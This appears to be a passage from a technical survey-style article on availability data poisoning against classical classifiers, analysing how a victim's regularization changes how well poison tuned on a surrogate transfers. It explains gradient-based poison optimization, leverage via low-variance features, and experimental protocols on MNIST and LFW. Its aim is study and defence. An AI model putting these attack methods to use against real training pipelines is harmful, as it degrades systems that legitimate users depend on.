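# How a victim model's regularization and complexity affect the transfer of poisoning attacks among classical learners

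## Poisoning, surrogate and victim models, and regularization

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes. Such attacks are possible wherever people train on data from sources they do not control. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, give the example of malware detection, where training samples often come from web repositories and from honeypots, which are machines left exposed to catch malicious code. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or dispute its verdicts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, note that a hostile user could gradually degrade it with wrong feedback.

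Suppose two companies train spam filters on the same poisoned messages with the same learning algorithm, but use different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights during training. One filter loses a little accuracy and the other loses a great deal. The attacker saw neither filter and tuned the poison on a substitute model, so the difference cannot come from an attack aimed at one of them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, reports that more regularized classifiers tend to resist poisoning better but are slightly less accurate on clean data. Not every experiment shows this pattern, and the reasons for it are less obvious than they seem.

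The victim, which many papers call the target, is the model trained on the poisoned data. The surrogate is the substitute model on which the attacker tunes the poison. An attack transfers if poison made for the surrogate also harms the victim.

In availability poisoning, the kind of attack at issue here, the attacker tries to raise the victim's error on test data of every kind until the system is of little use to its legitimate users. Cinà and colleagues also call this indiscriminate poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause errors on a few chosen test inputs without changing the model's other behaviour. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data so that the model misclassifies any later input that contains it. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and modifies an input after training so that the model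 gets it wrong.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An availability attacker wants to choose training points that will make the trained model as bad as possible. The difficulty is that the attacker cannot set the model's weights. Only the training procedure does that, and it tries to make the model good. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write this as one optimization problem nested inside another. For a set of poison points $P$ it reads

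$$\max_{P}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, w^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup P,\, w\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training set and $D_{\text{val}}$ is the validation set, a separate set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The lower level, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^{*}$ that minimize the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ on clean and poisoned points together. In the upper level, on the left, the attacker searches for the $P$ that makes these weights perform worst on the validation set.

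The loss $L$ measures only prediction errors, while $\mathcal{L}$ adds the regularization penalty to them. Regularization therefore affects the problem only through training. It changes how far the weights move when poisoned data is added, but not how the attacker measures success.

Biggio and colleagues were the first to use gradient ascent to solve a problem of this kind for support vector machines. Their attacker copies an example of one class, say a handwritten 7, and gives it the label of the other class, say 1. After training the model with this point included, the attacker computes which change to the point's features (here the brightness of its pixels) would raise the validation loss fastest. The attacker moves the point a small step in that direction, keeping its label fixed, and retrains the model, repeating this until a step barely raises the loss. For a linear classifier, the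 validation loss can keep growing as the point moves away from the real data, so the attacker must also bound the feature values. The validation loss has many local maxima, and the method finds a good one that may not be the highest. Even so, in their example runs on digits with 100 training examples, one such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

An attacker can optimize several poison points one after another. The usual measure of the attacker's budget is the poisoning fraction, the share of the final training set that is poison. An attacker who adds 125 poison points to 500 clean ones has a poisoning fraction of 125/625, or 20%.

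### What the attacker knows

To solve the two-level problem exactly, an attacker must be able to rerun the victim's training. Muñoz-González and colleagues split the necessary knowledge into four parts:

- the training data;
- the features, meaning the way in which numbers represent each example;
- the learning algorithm, together with the objective it minimizes;
- the weights that training produced.

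An attacker who has all four can mount a white-box attack, optimized directly against the victim. Few real attackers have this much knowledge, but researchers study the case to estimate the worst that could happen. Gradient ascent can underestimate the worst case if it stops at a local maximum.

Everyone else needs a surrogate. The attacker collects data that resemble the victim's, trains a model on them, solves the two-level problem for that model and sends the resulting points $\hat{P}$ to the victim. The victim then computes

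$$w_{\text{victim}} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{victim}}\big(D_{\text{victim}} \cup \hat{P},\, w\big),$$

and nothing in this line has any connection with the surrogate except $\hat{P}$ itself. If the victim's data or objective differ from the surrogate's, the points that were best against one model may be mediocre against the other.

Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish attacks with surrogate data from attacks with a surrogate learner. In the first, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and its objective but has to gather other examples from similar sources. In the second, the attacker has the training data, perhaps because they are public, but doesn't know the algorithm. An attacker who knows the algorithm may also use a surrogate learner because the two-level optimization problem for the real one is intractable. An attacker who lacks only the training data can copy the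 victim's regularization penalty, since it is part of the known objective, but one who has to guess the learner must also guess its regularization strength.

Demontis and colleagues give their black-box attacker both handicaps. The attacker knows the features, for instance that the inputs are pixels, but does not know the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the victim by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. They still assume that the surrogate data come, ideally, from the same distribution as the victim's. This assumption gives the attacker a real advantage, though a smaller one than access to the training set would.

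The idea of a surrogate is almost as old as research on poisoning. Cinà and colleagues date the first availability attacks to 2006, in computer security, where researchers used rules of thumb fitted to one application at a time. They credit two works with the first use of surrogates in poisoning. In one, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless. In the other, Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the true training set, conceded that this was generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could draw a substitute set from the same distribution.

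Both proposals concerned surrogate data, and work on transfer from one learning algorithm to another came later. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured such transfer for poisoning, though researchers had already measured it for evasion. Demontis and colleagues then varied the strength of regularization in both the surrogate and the victim. Most poisoning attacks under limited knowledge still rely on surrogates rather than queries, according to Cinà and colleagues. One likely reason is that a poisoner learns nothing from a query until the victim has retrained.

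### Four learners and their penalties

Most of the evidence concerns four classifiers. Each computes a score $f(x)$ for an input $x$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. In the linear versions, the score is $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept. Training labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$, so $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The objectives in the table are from the *Support Vector Machines* and *Linear Models* chapters of the manual for scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. The logistic regression objective is multiplied by a constant to match the form of the others, which does not change which weights are best.

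| Learner | Objective that training minimizes | Setting | Stronger regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i))$ | $C$ | lower $C$ |
| SVM with RBF kernel | the same, with $f(x) = w^{\top}\phi(x) + b$ | $C$ (and $\gamma$) | lower $C$ |
| Logistic regression | $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$ | $C$ | lower $C$ |
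| Ridge classifier | $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2$ | $\alpha$ | higher $\alpha$ |

All four add a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector to a sum of losses over the training points, but they differ in the loss they use.

The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any point on the correct side of the boundary with $y f(x)$ of at least 1 and grows in a straight line as the point moves the wrong way. Points with zero loss and room to spare have no effect on the solution. An equivalent formulation, the dual, makes this visible. It gives each training point its own coefficient $a_i$ and builds the score from them:

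$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le a_i \le C.$$

The support vectors are the training points with coefficients above zero. $C$ caps the coefficient of every training point, including poison points. If a poison point's coefficient falls to zero, the point has no effect and the attack of Biggio and colleagues stalls.

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two inputs, and the function $\phi$ in the table is the mapping into a higher-dimensional space that the kernel implies. A linear SVM uses the dot product as its kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is $K(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 for nearby points and falls towards 0 with distance, so the decision boundary can curve. With a larger $\gamma$, each training example influences a smaller region around it. An RBF SVM therefore has two settings, $C$ and $\gamma$, that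 affect how closely it can follow the data, and a fair test of regularization changes $C$ while keeping $\gamma$ fixed.

Logistic regression replaces the hinge loss with a smooth curve that approaches zero without reaching it, so every training point keeps some influence. The ridge classifier treats the labels as numbers to predict and squares the error. A point with label $+1$ and score 3 is on the correct side but has a loss of 4, because its score exceeds the label by 2. According to scikit-learn's manual, squared loss can in practice give accuracy similar to that of the other losses, though it may seem a questionable choice for classification.

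Raising $C$ weakens regularization because $C$ multiplies the losses, which gives fitting the data more weight relative to the penalty. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens regularization because $\alpha$ multiplies the penalty itself. For ridge models, scikit-learn gives the conversion $C = 1/\alpha$. Theoretical papers often write the weight on the penalty as $\lambda$, which rises with regularization as $\alpha$ does. Where the objective is the average loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the conversion is $\lambda = 1/(nC)$ for $n$ training points. With 500 points, $C = 100$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.00002$ and $C = 0.01$ to $\lambda = 0.2$. Because $\lambda$ depends on $n$, adding poison points weakens the regularization slightly if the victim keeps $C$ fixed. At $C = 0.01$, adding 125 poison points to the original 500 lowers $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.16.

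Notation in this literature is easy to misread. Demontis and colleagues use the letter alpha for the ridge penalty, the fraction of poison and the SVM's dual coefficients, but only the ridge penalty measures regularization.

### Overfitting, clean error and complexity

The ridge classifier is the simplest example of what the penalty does. With one feature and no intercept, its best weight is $w = \sum_i x_i y_i \,/\, (\sum_i x_i^2 + \alpha)$. If both sums equal 100, the weight is 1 without a penalty, 0.91 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.5 at $\alpha = 100$. Shrinking a single weight does not change the sign of any prediction, but with many features it can, because the shrinkage is uneven. The penalty reduces the weights most along directions in which the training data vary little, where the data give the least evidence about what the weight should be.

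A weakly regularized model can use those directions. It can overfit, which means that it fits accidents of its training sample, such as a mislabelled example or a stray pixel that happens to separate two images, and then does worse on new data than on the training data. Too strong a penalty causes underfitting, in which the model misses real differences between the classes and makes many mistakes on training and test data alike. The manual's advice is to lower $C$ when the observations are noisy. Poison resembles noise in some ways, but attackers choose it to do as much harm as they can, so advice for noisy data cannot settle the question by itself.

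Underfitting also complicates any claim that a model is robust. As $C$ approaches zero, the weights of an SVM shrink to zero, and it assigns every input to the same class. Its error on a balanced test set is then 50% with or without poisoning, so the attack has no effect on its error, but the classifier is useless. A comparison between victims therefore needs to include the clean error (the test error without poisoning) as well as the error under attack. Suppose poisoning raises a weakly regularized victim's error from 3% to 20% and a strongly regularized victim's error from 6% to 12%. The strongly regularized victim's error rises less and is lower under attack, but it is three percentage points higher when there is no attack.

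Demontis and colleagues describe these differences in terms of complexity, a learning algorithm's capacity to fit its training data. Regularization is one way to control complexity; others are the number of neurons in a neural network and the depth of the trees in a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They compare complexity only between models from the same learning algorithm, because different algorithms can have different losses in their objectives. For example, $C = 1$ multiplies a hinge loss in an SVM, which is zero for well-classified points, but a loss in logistic regression that is never zero, so the same value of $C$ does not give both models equal freedom to fit. It is also unclear whether an SVM at one setting is more complex than a ridge classifier at another, and if the SVM is more vulnerable, the cause may be the loss rather than the regularization.

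They therefore train two versions of each learner, a high-complexity one (H) with weak regularization and a low-complexity one (L) with strong regularization. These labels are relative, even within one algorithm. In their evasion experiments on handwritten digits, the ridge classifier with $\alpha = 10$ is the L model because the other version has $\alpha = 1$. In their poisoning experiments, which use the same kind of digits but a much smaller training set, the same setting gives the H model because the other version has $\alpha = 100$.

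## What theory predicts about regularized victims

Explaining why regularization helps requires showing how far the victim's weights move when an attacker adds or shifts a training point, and how much that movement increases test error. For small shifts and smooth convex objectives, the movement has an exact formula that includes the regularization penalty, but the relation between the movement and test error is less exact.

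### The gradient of the damage

Take one poison point with features $x_c$ and a fixed label. Training is complete when the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights is zero:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w^{*}) = 0.$$

If the attacker moves $x_c$ slightly, the old weights no longer satisfy this condition, and retraining shifts them until they do. A technique called implicit differentiation gives the size of the shift without any retraining. Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiate the whole condition with respect to $x_c$, taking into account that $w^{*}$ depends on $x_c$ too:

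$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial w^{*}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla^2_w\mathcal{L} = 0.$$

They solve this for the derivative of the weights and multiply the result by $\nabla_w L$, the rate at which the validation loss changes with the weights. For a model whose validation loss depends on the poison only through its weights, the result is

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L})\,(\nabla^2_w\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L.$$

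This is the poisoning gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves the point. Its left-hand factor measures how strongly moving the point disturbs the training condition, and its right-hand factor measures how much the validation loss changes with the weights. The factor between them is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The Hessian describes how sharply the objective curves upwards around the optimal weights. Where it curves more sharply, the same disturbance moves the weights less. A squared penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, which makes the weights harder to move.

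The formula requires a non-singular Hessian, meaning that the objective must curve in every direction. The penalty guarantees this. Without the penalty, a least-squares classifier trained on 500 images of 784 pixels each has at least 284 directions in which its weights can change without altering any training score, so the Hessian has no inverse.

The hinge loss of an SVM is not differentiable everywhere, so Biggio and colleagues differentiate the optimality conditions of the dual problem instead. These conditions divide the training points into three groups: those with a coefficient of zero, those on the margin with a coefficient between zero and $C$, and those with a coefficient of $C$. The gradient is valid only while no point changes group, so the attack takes small steps of fixed length and updates the SVM after each one.

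### Gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability

Demontis and colleagues define the transferability of a poison point as the validation loss of the victim after training on it. The point starts at $x$, and the attacker moves it by a perturbation $\hat\delta$ computed on the surrogate. For a small move, a linear approximation gives

$$L(x + \hat\delta) \approx L(x) + \hat\delta^{\top} g,$$

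where $g$ is the victim's poisoning gradient at $x$. The attacker does not know $g$ and has to use the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$. If the attacker may move the point by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the best move on the surrogate covers the full distance along $\hat g$, so $\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\hat g/\lVert\hat g\rVert$. The victim's loss then rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \varepsilon\, S R \;\le\; \varepsilon\, S, \qquad S = \lVert g\rVert, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

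The gradient size $S$ determines the largest possible increase in the victim's loss, $\varepsilon S$, which a white-box attacker would achieve by moving the point along $g$. The gradient alignment $R$, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, is the ratio of the transferred increase to this white-box increase. The surrogate is as useful to the attacker as the victim would be when $R = 1$, but the attack leaves the victim's loss unchanged when $R = 0$ and lowers it when $R$ is negative.

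Demontis and colleagues derive these relations for evasion and extend them to poisoning by replacing the loss on the altered test input with the validation loss of the retrained victim. The algebra is the same, but computing the gradient now requires differentiating through training.

Their third quantity, loss variability, concerns the surrogate alone:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2.$$

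Here $\hat\ell$ is the surrogate's loss at a given attack point, and the averages run over surrogate training sets drawn from the same distribution. For poisoning, $\hat\ell$ is again the validation loss. A high $V$ means the peaks of the surrogate's loss move when its training data change, so gradient ascent to one of those peaks may produce an attack point that is harmless to a victim trained on other data. $V$ comes from a separate, informal argument about where gradient ascent ends up, and it does not appear in the formula for $\Delta L$.

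Demontis and colleagues compare $S$ and $V$ only between models from the same learning algorithm, whereas $R$ can be compared across any surrogates for a given victim. For a fixed surrogate, the victim's regularization can affect the transferred damage through both $S$ and $R$, which may change in opposite directions. Suppose stronger regularization lowers $S$ from 2 to 1 but raises $R$ from 0.3 to 0.8 because the surrogate is also strongly regularized. The white-box increase then falls from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, while the transferred increase rises from $0.6\varepsilon$ to $0.8\varepsilon$. So even if stronger regularization always lowered $S$, it would not always reduce the damage from transferred poison.

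### How the penalty limits a single point

Demontis and colleagues attribute the smaller $S$ of a strongly regularized victim to the smoother function it learns. This explains nearly all of the effect for evasion, because a smooth function's output changes little when its input changes. For poisoning, the regularization penalty has to limit how much a training point changes the weights, and it does so somewhat differently in each learner.

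**Ridge.** The ridge classifier is the easiest case because its weights have a closed form. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, write that form with a singular value decomposition, which splits the training data into perpendicular directions. Along a direction $v$, let $s$ be the sum of the squared values that the training points take (an eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs). Leaving out the intercept, the weight along $v$ is

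$$w_v = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,(v^{\top}x_i)}{s + \alpha}.$$

The penalty replaces $1/s$ with $1/(s+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 100$, it halves the weight along a direction with $s = 100$ but divides the weight along a direction with $s = 1$ by 101.

In statistics, a training point's leverage is its power to pull the fit towards its own label. A point has high leverage if it lies far out along a direction in which the other points barely vary, because they do little to constrain the fit there. In image data, such a direction could be a pixel that is dark in almost every training example. An attacker who brightens that pixel in one mislabelled image can almost completely determine its weight in an unregularized model. The penalty removes most of that power but has little effect on the fit in directions where the training data vary widely.

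**Logistic regression.** Demontis and colleagues give the Hessian of logistic regression as

$$\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L} = C\sum_i z_i\, x_i x_i^{\top} + I, \qquad z_i = p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training point $i$ and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the penalty. The pull of a poison point on the weights also carries a factor of $C$. Dividing both by $C$ shows that the penalty adds $1/C$ to every eigenvalue of the data's own curvature, just as $\alpha$ does in ridge. In their poisoning experiments on digits, the two settings are $C = 10$, which adds 0.1, and $C = 0.01$, which adds 100.

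Weakly regularized models are also sensitive because their scores can be large. In the formula, the factor $z_i$ is 0.25 when a point's score is 0, but only about 0.007 when it is 5. A model with large scores therefore gets little curvature from its data, as well as little from its penalty.

The same structure holds for a wide class of kernel methods. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) proves that, for smooth convex losses, infinitesimal contamination affects the fitted function through the inverse of a Hessian, and the penalty adds $2\lambda$ to that Hessian. If the kernel is bounded, like the RBF, and the loss has a bounded slope, like the logistic loss, the effect of a single point is also bounded. The squared loss has no such bound in regression, where labels can take any value. In a ridge classifier the labels are only $+1$ and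 $-1$, but the effect of a poison point still grows with the gap between its score and its label.

**SVM.** In an SVM, the poisoning gradient that Biggio and colleagues derived is multiplied by $a_c$, the coefficient of the poison point. Demontis and colleagues' main theoretical evidence on poisoning is that $a_c$, and therefore the gradient, is larger in a weakly regularized model. This is plausible because $C$ caps the coefficient. A mislabelled point deep on the wrong side of the boundary has a coefficient equal to $C$, so its coefficient is 0.01 in a victim with $C = 0.01$ and could rise as high as 100 in one with $C = 100$.

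However, this comparison overstates the protection. Lowering $C$ also lowers the coefficients of the clean points, and dividing all the coefficients by the same number does not change the direction of the boundary. The poison point's influence on that direction depends on its share of the total. The optimality conditions require the coefficients of the two classes to have equal sums. When $C$ is high, a few points can account for most of the total, and one poison point with a large coefficient forces points of the other class to balance it. Lowering $C$ prevents any one coefficient from becoming much larger than the others.

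As the regularization penalty grows, all of these learners approach the same rule. When $\alpha$ is much larger than every $s$, the denominators in the ridge formula are almost equal and the weights become proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Logistic regression has the same limit because, when the weights are near zero, its loss has the same slope for every training point. If the two classes are of equal size, this sum points from the average of one class to the average of the other.

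For SVMs, Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, proved that the direction of the weights equals the difference of the class averages exactly, and not only in the limit, once $C$ is below

$$C_{\text{small}} = \frac{2}{\max(n_+, n_-)\,D^2}.$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the class sizes and $D$ is the largest distance between two points of opposite classes. Below this threshold, the margin is guaranteed to be so wide that every point lies inside it and every coefficient equals $C$. This may also happen at values of $C$ above the threshold. The result also holds for kernels, with averages taken in the kernel's feature space.

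In an average of 250 points, each point has 1/250 of the weight. A poison point that lies far away can still shift the average more than other points do, so even here the victim needs limits on the feature values. An averaging rule can still be accurate on clean data. For one family of Gaussian data, *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives an error bound for ridge that becomes the bound for the averaging rule as the penalty grows, and more regularization always helps there. The same rule would underfit data whose informative directions have little variance.

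The SVM result depends on equal class sizes, which an attacker can change. Carmichael and Marron proved that when the classes are unequal and $C$ is below half of $C_{\text{small}}$, the SVM assigns every training point to the larger class. The direction of the weights remains good, but the intercept becomes large enough to determine every prediction. In their example, adding one point to one of two 20-point classes makes an SVM with a very small $C$ put everything in that class. An extremely regularized SVM trained on balanced data is therefore fragile, since a single poison point of any kind can unbalance the classes. In practice, $C$ is usually much larger. With 250 points per class and $D = 10$, the threshold is 0.00008, while Demontis and colleagues used $C = 0.01$ for their strongly regularized linear SVM.

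### A ridge example with two features

The following example is the author's own. It has 100 clean points, two features and no intercept. The first feature predicts the label, while the second varies little and carries no information. The sums over the clean points are

$$\sum x_1^2 = 100,\quad \sum x_1 y = 100,\quad \sum x_2^2 = 1,\quad \sum x_2 y = 0,\quad \sum x_1 x_2 = 0.$$

For instance, every point could have $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = \pm 0.1$.

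On clean data, the weights are $(1, 0)$ at $\alpha = 0$ and $(0.5, 0)$ at $\alpha = 100$. The penalty halves the weight vector, but both classifiers make the same decisions because those depend only on the vector's direction.

The attacker now adds one poison point at $(0, 3)$ with label $+1$. The sum of $x_2^2$ rises from 1 to 10 and the sum of $x_2 y$ from 0 to 3, so the weights become

$$w = \left(\frac{100}{100+\alpha},\; \frac{3}{10+\alpha}\right).$$

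At $\alpha = 0$ this is $(1, 0.3)$, which is 16.7 degrees away from the clean direction. At $\alpha = 100$ it is $(0.5, 0.027)$, which is 3.1 degrees away. The penalty halves the useful weight and divides the harmful one by 11.

The advantage shrinks if the attacker adds the same point several times:

| Copies of the poison point | Turn at $\alpha = 0$ | Turn at $\alpha = 10$ | Turn at $\alpha = 100$ |
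|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7° | 9.4° | 3.1° |
| 5 | 18.1° | 16.4° | 11.6° |
| 11 | 18.3° | 18.3° | 18.3° |
| 20 | 18.3° | 19.1° | 23.1° |

After one copy, the unregularized model already gives the poison point a score of 0.9, close to its label of 1, so further copies barely change the model. The model with $\alpha = 100$ gives the point a score of only 0.08, so each new copy shifts it nearly as much as the one before.

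With eleven copies, which make up 10% of the training set, the sum of $x_2^2$ reaches 100 and equals that of $x_1^2$. The penalty then shrinks both weights by the same factor and offers no protection. With more copies, it shrinks the useful weight more than the harmful one, so the strongly regularized model turns further than a weakly regularized one. Ridge protects the directions in which the training data vary little, but the poison is part of the training data and adds variation in the direction it attacks. Transfer experiments are needed to show whether real victims lose their protection in this way.

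Errors appear when test points lie between the old boundary and the new one, so the angle between the two boundaries does not determine the error rate by itself. With the clean points suggested above, no point changes sides at any angle in the table, because they all lie far from the boundary.

The example also shows how the choice of surrogate can matter. Suppose the attacker adds one point $(0, x)$ and tunes $x$ on a surrogate with the same clean data. The second weight is then $x/(1 + \alpha + x^2)$. It rises until $x = \sqrt{1+\alpha}$ and falls afterwards, because a point far out can satisfy its label with a small weight. The best value is 1 on an unregularized surrogate and about 10 on one with $\alpha = 100$. The two poison points have these effects:

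| Surrogate | Poison point | Turn of victim with $\alpha = 0$ | Turn of victim with $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | $(0, 1)$ | 26.6° | 1.1° |
| $\alpha = 100$ | $(0, 10)$ | 5.7° | 5.7° |

Each victim turns furthest when the surrogate has the same regularization. The strongly regularized victim seems almost immune if the attacker used the unregularized surrogate, but it is no safer than the other victim if the attacker used the strongly regularized surrogate. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, the two models' gradients with respect to $x$ have opposite signs, so their alignment is $R = -1$ and a change in $x$ that harms one victim helps the other.

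### From the bound to real poisoning attacks

$\varepsilon S$ is an upper bound on the damage, so reducing it does not guarantee less damage. No theorem guarantees that regularization lowers $S$, either. The inverse Hessian shrinks as the penalty grows, but the factor $\nabla_w L$ can grow at the same time. A strongly regularized model does not minimize its prediction loss, so the gradient of its validation loss with respect to the weights may still be large.

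In the ridge example this effect is large enough to reverse the order. If the poison point is at $(0, 3)$, the attacker can move both features, and the loss is the summed squared error on a validation set with the same sums as the clean data, then $S$ is 0.19 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.46 at $\alpha = 100$. Nearly all of the larger value comes from moves that push the first weight further below 1, which raises the squared loss but has little effect on decisions. The direction of the weight vector is about nine times more sensitive in the unregularized model. $S$ therefore indicates changes in loss but can mislead about changes in error. Demontis and colleagues say only that strongly regularized classifiers tend to have smaller gradients, and their evidence for this in poisoning is mainly experimental.

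#### The linear approximation

Demontis and colleagues note that their approximation may hold for larger perturbations if the classifier is linear or has little curvature. This is reassuring for evasion, but in poisoning what matters is the curvature of the validation loss as a function of the poison point. That function is curved even for a linear classifier, because the victim retrains at each position of the point. In the ridge example, the second weight rises and then falls as the point moves out.

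The approximation also fails as the number of poison points grows. Extrapolating from an infinitesimal amount of the poison point $(0, 3)$ to a whole copy predicts a second weight of 3 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.030 at $\alpha = 100$. The true values are 0.3 and 0.027. The linear estimate therefore implies that the penalty shrinks this weight by a factor of about 100, when the true factor is 11. The error is large without a penalty because the new point adds so much curvature.

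Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the same kind of approximation on real data. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training points, retrained logistic regression models, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. The predictions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. The correlation improved as regularization grew stronger.

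Koh and colleagues removed points, whereas a poisoner adds them. Removing points reduces curvature and makes the remaining model easier to move, so the linear estimate tends to be too small. When points are added, the estimate tends to be too large, as in the ridge example. A large penalty improves the approximation in both cases because it supplies curvature that does not depend on the data. Koh and colleagues also proved that the error of a more accurate approximation, which recalculates the curvature after the removal, is at most proportional to $1/(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the unpenalized Hessian. This bound also shrinks as the penalty $\lambda$ grows. The theory is therefore least reliable for weakly regularized victims, which it predicts are the most vulnerable.

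Some results need no linear approximation. For losses with a bounded slope, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* shows that the fitted function moves by at most a constant times $q/\lambda$ when any fraction $q$ of the data is arbitrary contamination. The theorem concerns regression, but most results in the paper have counterparts for classification.

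The bound is very loose. The figures below assume that it holds with the same constants for an SVM with an RBF kernel and 500 training points. The paper's penalty is $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$ rather than $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so $\lambda = 1/(2nC)$. At $C = 0.01$, poisoning 1% of the data can change any score by at most 0.2, which is a useful guarantee when the margin lies at a score of 1. At 20% poison the limit is 4, enough to reverse most decisions. At $C = 100$ and 1% poison, the limit is 2,000. The theorem therefore shows that the worst case improves with regularization, but it is little help in predicting how two practical victims would compare.

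*Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (2009) proves that slight changes in the data hardly affect an SVM with a fixed $\lambda$. The guarantee fails if $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A victim who keeps $C$ fixed while collecting more data therefore loses the guarantee, because $\lambda$ is then inversely proportional to $n$.

#### Distance limits and feature limits

The derivation assumes that the attacker can move the point at most a distance $\varepsilon$, and it ignores the bounds on feature values. A distance limit makes sense in evasion, because a heavily altered input may no longer be the malware or digit the attacker wanted to pass off. Poisoners usually have no such limit. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) restricts only the lowest and highest value of each feature, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues likewise allow numerical features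 to take any value between 0 and 1. An image with 784 pixels in that range can move a distance of up to 28.

Under such limits, a small gradient protects the victim less than the formula suggests. Each unit of distance does little damage, but the attacker can move the point as far as the box allows. In a two-dimensional test with a linear SVM, the attack of Biggio and colleagues moved its point to a corner of the permitted region because the validation loss kept growing. If the loss were exactly linear, the best attack would push each feature to the limit indicated by the sign of its gradient. Transfer would then depend on whether the surrogate and the victim agree on those signs, especially for the features that matter most to the victim, and the alignment cosine $R$ would no longer be the exact ratio of transferred to white-box damage.

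#### The damage at the starting point

Poison points usually start as mislabelled copies, which do harm even before the attacker moves them. In the linear formula, this damage is part of the constant term $L(x)$, while $S$ and $R$ describe only what the movement adds. An experiment that compares victims at 20% poison measures the combined damage, and a regularized victim might resist the wrong labels, the movement or both.

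In a test on all ten digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that optimized points were much more harmful than randomly flipped labels, and that less than 6% poisoning points almost doubled the error. Cinà and colleagues, however, did not use the poisoning gradient. Their method places wrongly labelled points where the estimated density of the other class is highest, so that they look as typical of that class as possible. Against linear SVMs and logistic regression on pairs of digits, it did about as much damage as the gradient-based attacks, and sometimes more when the victim was weakly regularized.

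Victims with $C = 100$ were again less robust than victims with $C = 1$. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gradients of regularized models, but they did not use such gradients to place their poison, which lies among typical examples and so has little leverage. The limit on each point's share of the weight explains the result more directly, because it applies to a mislabelled point wherever the attacker puts it.

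## Transfer experiments on linear and kernel victims

The theory does not establish whether strongly regularized victims are harmed less by transferred poison, or whether any advantage lasts as the amount of poison grows. The main evidence comes from experiments that Demontis and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019. They trained an SVM, a logistic regression, a ridge classifier and an RBF SVM, each with weak and strong regularization, and used all eight models as both surrogates and victims.

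### The 2019 protocol

The first task is to tell handwritten 8s from 9s in MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale digit images. Each image has 784 pixels, with values scaled to between 0 and 1. The victim trains on 500 clean images, the attacker measures the validation loss on 1,000 others, and the test set contains a further 1,000. The poisoning fraction goes up to 20%, which corresponds to 125 poison points, while 5% corresponds to about 26.

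The second task uses Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people. Demontis and colleagues kept the six people with the most pictures and trained classifiers to separate the most photographed person (530 images) from the other five (758 images). The training, validation and test sets have 300 images each, so 20% poison means 75 points. Results for both tasks are means over ten random splits of the data.

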